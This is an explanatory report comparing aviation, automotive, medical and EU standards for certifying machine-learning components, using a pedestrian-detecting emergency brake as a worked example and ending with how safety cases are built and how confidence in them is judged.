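EASA's aim is learning assurance, which means adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the component performs, generalises and withstands disturbances as required. EASA's concept papers divide learning assurance into objectives. One is to quantify generalisation bounds, but the MLEAP Consortium could not make these bounds tight enough to be useful for networks with millions of parameters. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants in practice combine theoretical analysis with extensive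 testing on varied data. For a large network, the testing will have to provide nearly all of the evidence.

EASA initially accepts no machine learning at assurance levels A or B. This applies even when the network is only a small part of a larger system, because applicants must treat it with the full rigour of its assigned level. EASA would therefore not currently approve the runway system that Paul and colleagues studied, which is at level A.

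### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been developing a joint standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, based on the W-shaped process. Their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

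The first version of the standard covers only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen, up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors, on which EUROCAE is preparing separate reports. A developer could therefore meet every objective in the standard even if no one had tested the model against attacks or observed pilots using it.

Level C is also roughly where testing the finished product stops being practical. Guidance for large aircraft allows a "major" failure, the worst that level C software should be able to cause, about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this rate with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would fly that many in one year. The limit for the failures that level B software can cause is 100 times stricter, so the same fleet would need 100 years. Authorities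 apply these rates to failures of aircraft systems, not directly to software, so the comparison is only approximate.

### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA has not written a general set of rules for machine learning. It prefers to learn from real projects, starting with low-risk ones, and to work within existing rules where it can. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should write requirements for. The questions in the table are invented examples for a cruising-altitude adviser.

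| Characteristic | What it means | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | How often does it choose the altitude given in the data? |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain and outside it | What does it recommend for a weight the aircraft cannot have? |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | How far off is it on flights it was not trained on? |
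| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How much should anyone trust this recommendation? |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes | Does one degree of air temperature move the advice by 4,000 feet? |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the data | Do the data include heavy aircraft in very warm air? |

"Precision" here has a different meaning from the precision of a pedestrian detector.

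Applicants have to show that the deployed system meets each requirement. The six items on the list suit a small network with measurable inputs. When the inputs are camera images, nobody can list all the valid ones, so whether the data is complete becomes a matter of judgement. None of the six items covers what an attacker might do or how a pilot responds to the output.

### Judging the process or the finished model

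The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. A team can follow a careful process and still produce a detector that misses people at dusk.

In its slides, the committee defends its approach by noting that engineers still set performance requirements for the whole system, and that a deployed model that doesn't meet its requirements is "not qualified", however well its developers followed the process. A safety analysis determines how many objectives apply. The cap at level C and the ban on learning in operation limit the damage if the process misses a problem. The committee also wants to keep the existing aviation standards unchanged and add only what machine learning requires.

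Tests of the finished model and records of its development are each weak evidence without the other. An inspector who has only the finished model can measure its error on a test set, but can't tell whether the developers tried 20 versions on the same images and kept the one that happened to score best. Development records can reveal this, but they can't be converted into a failure rate. Aviation regulators have long accepted such records for conventional software, where reviewers can trace each requirement to the code. Reviewers can't do that with a neural network, so the FAA has good reason to ask for more evidence about the model itself. The FAA's argument is stronger at levels C and D, where enough testing is possible. At levels A and B, neither approach is currently sufficient.

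A manufacturer that sells in both Europe and the United States may have to produce both sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that duplicate work could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They want the two authorities to run joint pilot projects and recognise each other's findings under their existing safety agreement. This would save their employers money, but joint projects would also show whether the two approaches lead to the same decision about the same system.

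### How Collins got its network accepted

Collins used a neural network for its cruising-altitude adviser because the conventional algorithm needs a lot of computing power. The company chose a function with little potential for harm so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and how Collins had collected them, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then used an issue paper, the FAA's usual document for settling a question that existing rules don't answer. The approved issue paper records a means of compliance, an agreed way to show that a product meets the rules. It applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards, so Collins doesn't have to renegotiate it for each one.

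Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms if applicants supply enough evidence. Their conclusion applies to a level D system whose advice a pilot can ignore. The case is also easier than most because a conventional algorithm can supply the right answers for any flight, while no such algorithm exists for finding pedestrians.

### Road vehicles

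Different standards apply to a car's automatic emergency braking system depending on why it fails. ISO 26262 applies if a memory fault or programming error makes the car brake for no reason. ISO 21448 applies if every part works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI and covers causes of failure such as training data that includes no wheelchair users.

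ISO 26262 uses four assurance levels, from A to D. D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is. Engineers rate a hazard's severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. If engineers give ghost braking the worst rating on all three, the function needs level D. If drivers could easily control it and the other two ratings stayed the same, the function would need only level B. At level D, the standard sets a target of fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours, but it gives no such figure for software errors.

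**ISO 21448** requires manufacturers to set an acceptance criterion, test the hazardous scenarios they know about and look for unknown ones. It gives a formula for how far to drive in testing, but the manufacturer chooses the criterion and the confidence level. It does not cover attacks or hardware faults.

Under **ISO/PAS 8800**, engineers should derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data throughout the data's life cycle, argue from evidence that the component is safe enough, and monitor it after release. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must convert into one or withdraw within six years.

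**UL 4600** covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to the emergency brake. It lists what a safety case must address, and it calls for independent assessment and indicators that show whether the case still holds in service. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a passing score.

All four are voluntary, though carmakers can write them into contracts with suppliers. UN regulations are binding in countries that apply them. Regulation 152 sets track tests for emergency brakes in passenger cars, including some in which a pedestrian dummy crosses in front of the car. A pass shows that the brake works in those situations, but a few dozen runs can't show that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, and the dummy doesn't represent everyone who might cross a road.

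The rules for fully autonomous vehicles that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 rely less on such tests. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks, assesses its safety case, and runs its own tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report problems. One text, draft Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

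A fixed list of tests would be easier to enforce than an audit and harder to argue about. But Waymo's school-bus fault appeared in a software update, so test results from the earlier version would not have revealed it. Auditors can examine how the manufacturer tests each new release as a whole. Their conclusions depend on how well they understand the system, and they have to rely heavily on documents the manufacturer wrote.

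### Medical devices

US law requires manufacturers to show the FDA that a medical device is safe and effective or, for most AI devices, substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The section on test sets covers the draft's advice on data from several sites, results for subgroups and separate test data. In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how people will use the output, assess the risk that users will misunderstand it, describe the model's limits in the labelling and plan how to detect a decline in performance after release.

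FDA guidance isn't binding, whether draft or final. The draft sets no minimum sensitivity, because the acceptable number of missed cases depends on the disease and on what doctors do next. A manufacturer can ask the FDA for its view of a planned study before spending money on it.

**Pre-approved change plans** deal with the problem that test results describe only the version tested. Normally, a manufacturer needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, calls for three parts:

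- **A description of the changes**, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of scanner.
- **A protocol** for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- **An impact assessment** of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes affect one another.

Suppose the plan requires the model to find at least 90% of cancers in every age group. If an update raises the average detection rate from 92% to 94%, but the updated model finds only 88% of cancers in women over 70, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes that the plan doesn't describe, such as using the model for another disease, may need a new submission.

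Approving a protocol for updates is better than approving each version separately, because it gives manufacturers less reason to leave a known fault in place. But a manufacturer might test every update on the same images, so the protocol should provide for new test data.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding and covers many sectors. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It also lists high-risk stand-alone uses, including use as a safety component in managing road traffic or water and electricity supplies.

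For these systems, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as poisoned data and adversarial examples. Other articles require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level and leaves the detail largely to European standards. Lawmakers postponed these requirements partly because those standards were late.

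Under the amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026 and published in the EU's EUR-Lex database, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. A manufacturer that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Engineers and lawyers will have to decide whether retraining a network is a significant change. If it is, a manufacturer may hesitate to fix a detector by retraining it, because that would end the exemption.

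The duties don't apply directly to every product:

- **A detector in a car or aircraft** is outside them. When the EU writes rules for cars and aircraft, it has to take the Act's requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to this.
- **A detector in a forklift truck** was within them until the 2026 amendment moved machinery out.
- **A network that reads medical scans** is still within them if the device needs an outside assessment. The assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the existing medical device procedure.

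### Machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers forklifts and industrial robots, applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. It requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that poorly describes a network frozen after training. The European Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI that reflect those of the AI Act, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

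In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the change leaves workers facing two years of uncertainty, and that standards cannot create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

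The same regulation also postponed the duties for other products to 2 August 2028, so the two-year wait is a weaker objection than it appears. The concern about what the new requirements will contain is more convincing. The Commission has to ensure a "consistent" level of protection, but nobody yet knows how it will translate duties such as automatic logging into rules for machines.

### Functional safety standards and AI

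Many industries base their safety standards on IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. For its three strictest safety levels, the standard advises against using AI to correct faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies other uses of AI by their role, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on it.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the properties they need. No known methods are sufficient for class III. The pedestrian detector is in class II at best, and only if the tests, monitors and other evidence are convincing enough. A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440, a specification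 that would set them.

### Security standards

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. In the EU, it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 156 requires a certified system for managing software updates. ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, explains how to analyze cybersecurity risks. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, estimate how feasible each attack is and how much harm it would do, and reduce the risks that are too high.

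These documents cover vehicles in general. An attacker can fool a vehicle's camera with a printed board beside the road, without breaking into any computer. A security team may therefore regard the attack as a perception problem, while a safety team following ISO 21448 leaves it out because it is deliberate. The manufacturer has to assign such attacks explicitly to one of the teams.

The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement and covers threats such as poisoned data and hidden instructions. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that is covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions there counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan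 for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components.

None of these documents specifies how many days of expert attack a model has to survive, or what robust accuracy it needs.

### The documents compared

| Document | Status | Binding? | Main evidence | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | | | | |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; replies to comments pending in September 2026 | No | Risk assessment, learning assurance, human factors | The most critical functions; learning in operation |
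| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | No | Learning assurance, extended to level 3 and new techniques | Binding rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; due 31 December 2026 | No | Objectives for data, training, testing and integration | Levels A and B, security, human factors |
| FAA issue papers | In use | For the projects concerned | Agreed case by case | General rules |
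| **Roads** | | | | |
| ISO 26262 | Current edition 2018 | No | Hazard analysis, software tests, hardware failure rates | Harm without a fault |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | No | Acceptance criterion, scenario and road tests | Faults, attackers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | No | Data and model evidence, safety argument | AI outside road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | First published 2020 | No | Safety case, independent assessment | Supervised driving, passing scores |
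| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted June 2026; not yet in force | Will be, where countries apply it | Audit, safety case, tests, monitoring | Driver assistance |
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft issued January 2025 | No | Subgroup results, usability, monitoring plan | Minimum accuracy |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Final since December 2024 | No | Planned changes, protocol, impact assessment | Changes outside the plan |
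| **Several sectors** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Accuracy, robustness, security, data, logs | Cars, aircraft and machinery, except indirectly |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Risk assessment; AI requirements to follow | AI requirements until the Commission adds them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | No | Methods matched to the class of AI | Requirements |
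| **Security** | | | | |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Where countries apply it | Security management, threat analysis | Accidental failures |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021 | No | Threat analysis and treatment of risks | Accidental failures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | No | Security measures throughout the AI's life | Accuracy and safety in ordinary use |

### Why so few documents set a number

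Regulators have good reasons not to set a required accuracy. An error rate of 5% might be harmless in an altitude adviser and deadly in an emergency brake, and the AI Act covers products as different as lifts and medical scanners. A component's accuracy is also a poor measure of the hazard, since a second sensor may catch its errors. If a law named a test set and a passing score, developers would tune their models to that test. If it required a very low failure rate, nobody could demonstrate compliance by testing.

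If the rules set no numerical threshold, the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and the assessor decides whether to accept it. Two assessors may decide differently about the same brake, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure may argue for a criterion because its product meets it. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is also hard to enforce in court, and it gives an honest company little idea of how much testing to budget for.

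Regulators can avoid much of this problem by limiting the harm from the whole system and leaving the component's accuracy to the engineers. Aviation regulators have done this for decades with limits per flight hour. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come close, with an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. With a stated figure, everyone knows what level of risk is under discussion, and a manufacturer can't quietly lower the standard after a bad test.

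The rules don't specify how to prove that a vehicle meets the target fatality rate. Under the zero-failure rule, proving it by road testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. A manufacturer therefore has to combine road tests with simulation, component tests and other evidence, and the rules give no formula for combining the results.

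## Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence can show that an emergency brake is fit for the road. Engineers therefore write a safety case, in which they state what they believe about the brake, why the evidence supports it and what could still be wrong.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians in low sun". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as the results of a test on 3,000 pedestrians in low sun. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument is that a detector that found these pedestrians should also find others like them. Engineers divide a large claim into subclaims until each is small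 enough to support directly. They also state their assumptions, for instance that the camera lens is clean.

Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. A reader can trace the top claim down to individual test reports and see where support is missing.

Engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recording of someone the detector missed in low sun. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all 3,000 pedestrians were filmed in one town. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, recommends that engineers keep these doubts in the case along with their answers. Otherwise,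 a later reader can't tell whether anyone considered them.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that engineers disagree about how resolving a doubt affects confidence in a claim. Some think it only restores the confidence they had before the doubt was raised. Others become more confident than before, because someone looked for a flaw and dealt with it. The second view is reasonable if the search was serious, but a developer could also raise confidence by resolving easy doubts.

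### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out what engineers must produce at each stage. The last column shows what Borg and colleagues produced for the emergency brake.

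| Stage | Required output | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the component, system and environment; safety requirements for the component | Find pedestrians when impact is less than four seconds away; reject objects unlike the training data |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements; evidence that they fit the safety requirements | Six performance and four robustness requirements, checked in a formal inspection |
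| 3. Data | Data requirements; separate development, test and verification data; checks on all of them | 185 GB of data, with eight simulated human figures |
| 4. Training | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | A network with about 7.5 million parameters, tested on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development | Results on 208,884 images, from engineers who had not developed the model |
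| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about hardware and use; tests of the integrated system | 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with small random changes |

Engineers finish each stage by writing the corresponding part of the safety argument. Borg and colleagues needed 34 documents, datasets and other items, even though their brake is designed only for clear days on country roads with no other traffic.

The verification data should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary driving does, so engineers have to weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in operation before estimating a failure rate. AMLAS also assumes that engineers have correctly identified the vehicle's hazards. A safety case for Cruise's pedestrian detector, for example, could have been flawless without mentioning that the car might drag someone after a collision. Paterson and colleagues therefore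 recommend combining AMLAS with methods that cover the whole system.

### BSI's worked example

The British standards body BSI has published an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects traffic signs for a self-driving car. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives the requirement for stop signs in four steps:

1. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs are tolerable per 1,000 miles.
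2. They use the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance to calculate how often it may miss one.
3. They work out how many images must show the sign, and from how far away, for the car to stop comfortably. The result is that the network must detect stop signs in 95% of images within 80 metres.
4. They convert this and two other requirements, on false detections and on position, into one score. The network's mean average precision must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

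Hawkins gives no figures for the first two steps, so readers can't check whether 95% is strict enough. In the fourth step, a network can get a good combined score despite making too many errors of one type, if it does well on the others. To justify the threshold, Hawkins proposes showing that detections too inaccurate for the score also violate the requirement to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. But the safety argument depends on the reverse, that any network with a good enough score also meets the position requirement.

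The example shows how engineers can deal with imperfect data. The car is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images were taken in Germany with a different camera from the car's. Engineers removed images of signs that Britain doesn't use, checked that the cameras were comparable and added synthetic images of heavy rain. The chosen network reached the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. This result can't support a claim about fog until someone shows how thick a real fog that level represents.

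### A requirement for the emergency brake

The same approach works for a missed pedestrian. Assume, with invented numbers, that the brake may fail to act in time for at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians whom the driver would otherwise hit and whom braking could save. Engineers divide this allowance among the possible causes:

| Cause | Allowance |
|---|---|
| The radar doesn't report the person | 2 in 10,000 |
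| The detector doesn't find the person in time | 4 in 10,000 |
| The monitor wrongly rejects the detection | 3 in 10,000 |
| The computer or the brakes fail | 1 in 10,000 |

The total can't exceed 1 in 1,000 if each part stays within its allowance, even when the failures are related.

The detector's allowance is per person, but test sets usually give a miss rate per image. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop. If someone steps out 40 metres ahead, the car can travel 16 metres before it must brake, and the camera can take about eight images in that time. If one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the detector fails only when it misses the person in all eight images.

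If misses were independent, the detector could miss 38% of images and still miss only 4 in 10,000 people in all eight of their images (0.376⁸). If it always missed a person in either all eight images or none, it could miss only 0.04% of images to achieve the same failure rate. The acceptable miss rate per image therefore varies almost a thousandfold, depending on how misses cluster.

A detector can therefore meet Borg and colleagues' 7% limit and still be far too dangerous. It may miss only 4 in 10,000 people, so if 1% of people go undetected in every image of them, it misses 25 times as many as allowed. A better requirement is that the detector find all but 4 in 10,000 people while the car can still stop.

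Tracking software, which links detections of the same object across images, can reduce ghost braking by waiting for several detections. If the detector mistakes an object for a pedestrian in 0.1% of images and the errors are independent, a car that brakes after a single detection in eight images will brake wrongly in 0.8% of cases. Requiring three detections reduces this to about 6 in 100 million. If the detector also misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and these misses are independent, the car would still miss only about 3 people in a million. The real benefit is smaller because a traffic cone that looks like a child in one image will probably look like one in the next.

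The monitor can also cancel the benefit of repeated images. In Borg and colleagues' design, an object stays rejected once the monitor rejects it, so if the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, later images can't correct the mistake. Adding the monitor raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2% of images.

### From missed pedestrians to collisions

Adding a second sensor doesn't always reduce missed pedestrians. If the emergency brake requires both the radar and the camera to detect a pedestrian, a miss by either one prevents braking. If either sensor could trigger the brakes alone, the car would miss a pedestrian only if both sensors did, but it would brake more often when nothing was there.

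If two sensors each miss 1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from heavy rain that blinds both at once, both miss about 1 person in 900. The shared cause makes a joint miss about ten times more likely, and testing each sensor separately would not reveal this.

The driver and the detector can share causes of failure too. The brake matters only when the driver has failed to react, so

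> collisions per km = pedestrians per km whom the driver would hit × share of them whom the brake fails to save

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 20% of people in low sun and 0.2% of everyone else. If 4% of pedestrians are in low sun, its average miss rate is about 1%. But if half of the pedestrians whom drivers overlook are in low sun, the detector misses about 10% of the pedestrians whom drivers overlook. Engineers therefore have to weight test results by the conditions in which drivers overlook people, as well as by the conditions in which people walk.

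Some collisions happen even when the detector works perfectly. Borg and colleagues simulated 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car had hardly slowed before the impact.

### The safety case for the brake

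The top claim covers both hazards, again with invented limits: on dry country roads in daylight, the brake fails to save no more than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians described above, and it activates without cause less than once per 500,000 km.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards and limits are right | Hazard analysis, braking distances, trials with drivers | Drivers may pay less attention once they trust the brake |
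| **Weakest link: the detector finds all but 4 in 10,000 people in time** | Test set of different people, with results for each condition | Some people may stay undetected in every image |
| The car stops in time after a detection | Closed-loop simulation, track tests | Real sensors and roads may differ from simulated ones |
| The software brakes whenever radar, detector and monitor agree | Mathematical proof | All three may agree on a wrong answer |
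| The network works correctly and fast enough on the car's computer | Comparison with the original, timing tests, fault injection | Rare delays and faults |
| The monitor wrongly rejects at most 3 in 10,000 people | Tests on people the detector has found | Low sun may affect every image of a person |
| Printed patterns by the road rarely cause ghost braking | Attacks adapted to this brake | Someone may find a better pattern |
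| Ghost braking occurs less than once per 500,000 km | 1.5 million km of silent operation without a false brake command | Customers may drive on different roads |
| The manufacturer will notice new problems after release | Incident reports, with mileage and software version | Drivers may not report ghost braking |

The detector's subclaim is the weakest because it needs a lot of evidence that is hard to collect. Under the zero-failure rule, the detector would have to go through about 7,500 independent encounters with pedestrians without a complete miss. Borg and colleagues' verification set contains 208,884 images, but these show only three simulated figures in 1,848 walks. Even if every walk counted as independent and the detector missed nobody, the test would support a limit of 16 misses per 10,000 encounters, which is looser than the subclaim requires. Borg and colleagues set their requirements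 per image, so they did not claim to meet the subclaim's limit.

### Judging confidence in the argument

After reading the case, an assessor still has to judge how likely the top claim is to be true. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases for real systems. The interviewees most often relied on peer review, searches for defeaters and checklists. They preferred these to numerical methods, which raised concerns about subjectivity and trustworthiness.

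The simplest numerical methods start with a probability for each part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies two of them to a small argument with seven parts. One multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%. With either method, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% for the whole argument. If an assessor were 95% confident in each of the nine subclaims for the brake, overall confidence would be 63% by multiplying and 55% by adding the doubts.

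Both calculations assume that the claim fails if any part fails. Confidence can be higher when separate arguments support the same claim. Two independent arguments that each give 80% confidence would together give 96%, but two arguments that rely on the same simulator are not independent.

Other methods use more detailed inputs:

- **Bayesian networks** also include how strongly each part supports the one above it.
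- **Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic** separate disbelief from lack of evidence. An assessor might put 70% on a claim being true, 5% on its being false and leave 25% undecided. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to updating confidence while a system is in use.
- **Baconian probability** counts answered doubts, such as 7 out of 10. It gives no indication of how serious the other three are.

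Critics object that the inputs are often guesses. If an assessor enters 97% instead of 99.3% for each of seven parts, the product falls from 95% to 81%, and there may be no measurement to show which figure is right. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing published examples of numerical methods and found some of the results implausible. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is ready.

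Barrett and colleagues agree that credible numbers are hard to obtain, but reply that producing them can improve the safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They also cite Bloomfield and Rushby, the developers of Assurance 2.0, who advise engineers to put any important probability in the claim itself and support it with evidence, as with the limit on ghost braking.

Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts so that the inputs would depend less on individual judgement. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may share the same mistakes. Numbers are useful for deciding which doubt to investigate next, but a total of 95%, on its own, is a poor reason to approve a brake.

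### Criticisms and independent assessment

Developers write a safety case to show that their product is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this and overlook the rest. Diemert and colleagues note that such confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents. One remedy is to search actively for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes searching for them with counter-cases, which argue against the original claims. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

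Another criticism is that safety cases can become paperwork, since a developer can supply every required document and still have a case that is wrong. In the emergency brake example, Borg and colleagues require that at most 1% of five-image sequences contain more than one image in which the detector misses a pedestrian, but their table of results gives the limit as 3%. With the monitor switched on, the measured rate was 2.3%. The system therefore failed the original requirement, but the verification report concluded that it met all requirements.

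This may be an editing mistake, and it harmed nobody because the brake exists only in a simulator. But verification by engineers who had not developed the detector did not prevent the error. Outsiders can find the error because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, detailed results, software and data. An assessor given only the conclusion would have had no reason to question it.

Assessors usually depend on evidence from the developer, who decides what to test and what to hand over. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside organisations check whether the evidence is authentic and complete, and that a registry keep every approved version of the safety case. Assessors should also receive the raw results, including failed tests, and run some of their own tests on data the developer has never had.

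Companies may resist such openness. Borg and colleagues found that industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what. An assessor of a real brake would need that information to judge whether the testers were independent.

The interviews by Diemert and colleagues don't show whether safety cases reduce accidents. The participants came from the researchers' professional contacts and described how they work, not how safe their products turned out to be. Borg and colleagues showed that engineers can complete a safety case with AMLAS, but their brake has no safety record on real roads. A direct test would compare similar products developed with and without safety cases, which is difficult in industries where everyone has to write a safety case.

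### What to repeat after retraining

The National Academies warn that small changes to training data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage of AMLAS to every update as well as to the first release. If engineers retrain the brake's detector with more images of people in low sun, they need to revisit most of the case:

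| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Review it; repeat it if the car's behaviour or conditions of use have changed |
| Data checks | Repeat for all new data |
| Test sets | Repeat in full and add images that developers have never used |
| Simulation | Repeat all scenarios, including those the old version passed |
| Proofs | Repeat those about the network; keep those about unchanged software |
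| Attacks | Repeat and adapt them to the new network |
| Hardware tests | Convert the network again, then compare outputs and timing |
| Monitor | Refit and retest it |
| Road tests | Replay old recordings; drive again for anything that replay can't show |
| User trials | Repeat if the new errors could change how people use the system |
| Safety records | Record the new version separately |

Engineers should refit the monitor to the new training data even if its software hasn't changed. Otherwise, it may reject the low-sun images they added to improve the detector. They should also compare the old and new versions' individual decisions, not just their averages, as they would after converting a network.

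Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down what each learned component assumes and what its output should satisfy, and updating this description along with the model and its training data. For the detector, one assumption might be that it receives ten images a second from one type of camera. Engineers can then see which parts of the safety case a change affects. A pre-approved change plan can specify which tests to repeat and what results count as a pass.

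A safety case sometimes has to change even though the model hasn't. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The model could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to return to the first stage of AMLAS and reconsider the hazards.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

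AI developers now also use safety cases for general-purpose models. The cyberattack argument that Barrett and colleagues examined is an inability argument, which aims to show that a model can't cause the harm even without safeguards. If a model can cause the harm, developers can instead argue that their controls prevent it or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

A safety case is harder to keep up to date when the model belongs to another company. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update their models without notice, so an organisation using them can't freeze the version it assessed. A hospital that builds a service on a supplier's language model could have a complete safety case for a version it no longer uses.
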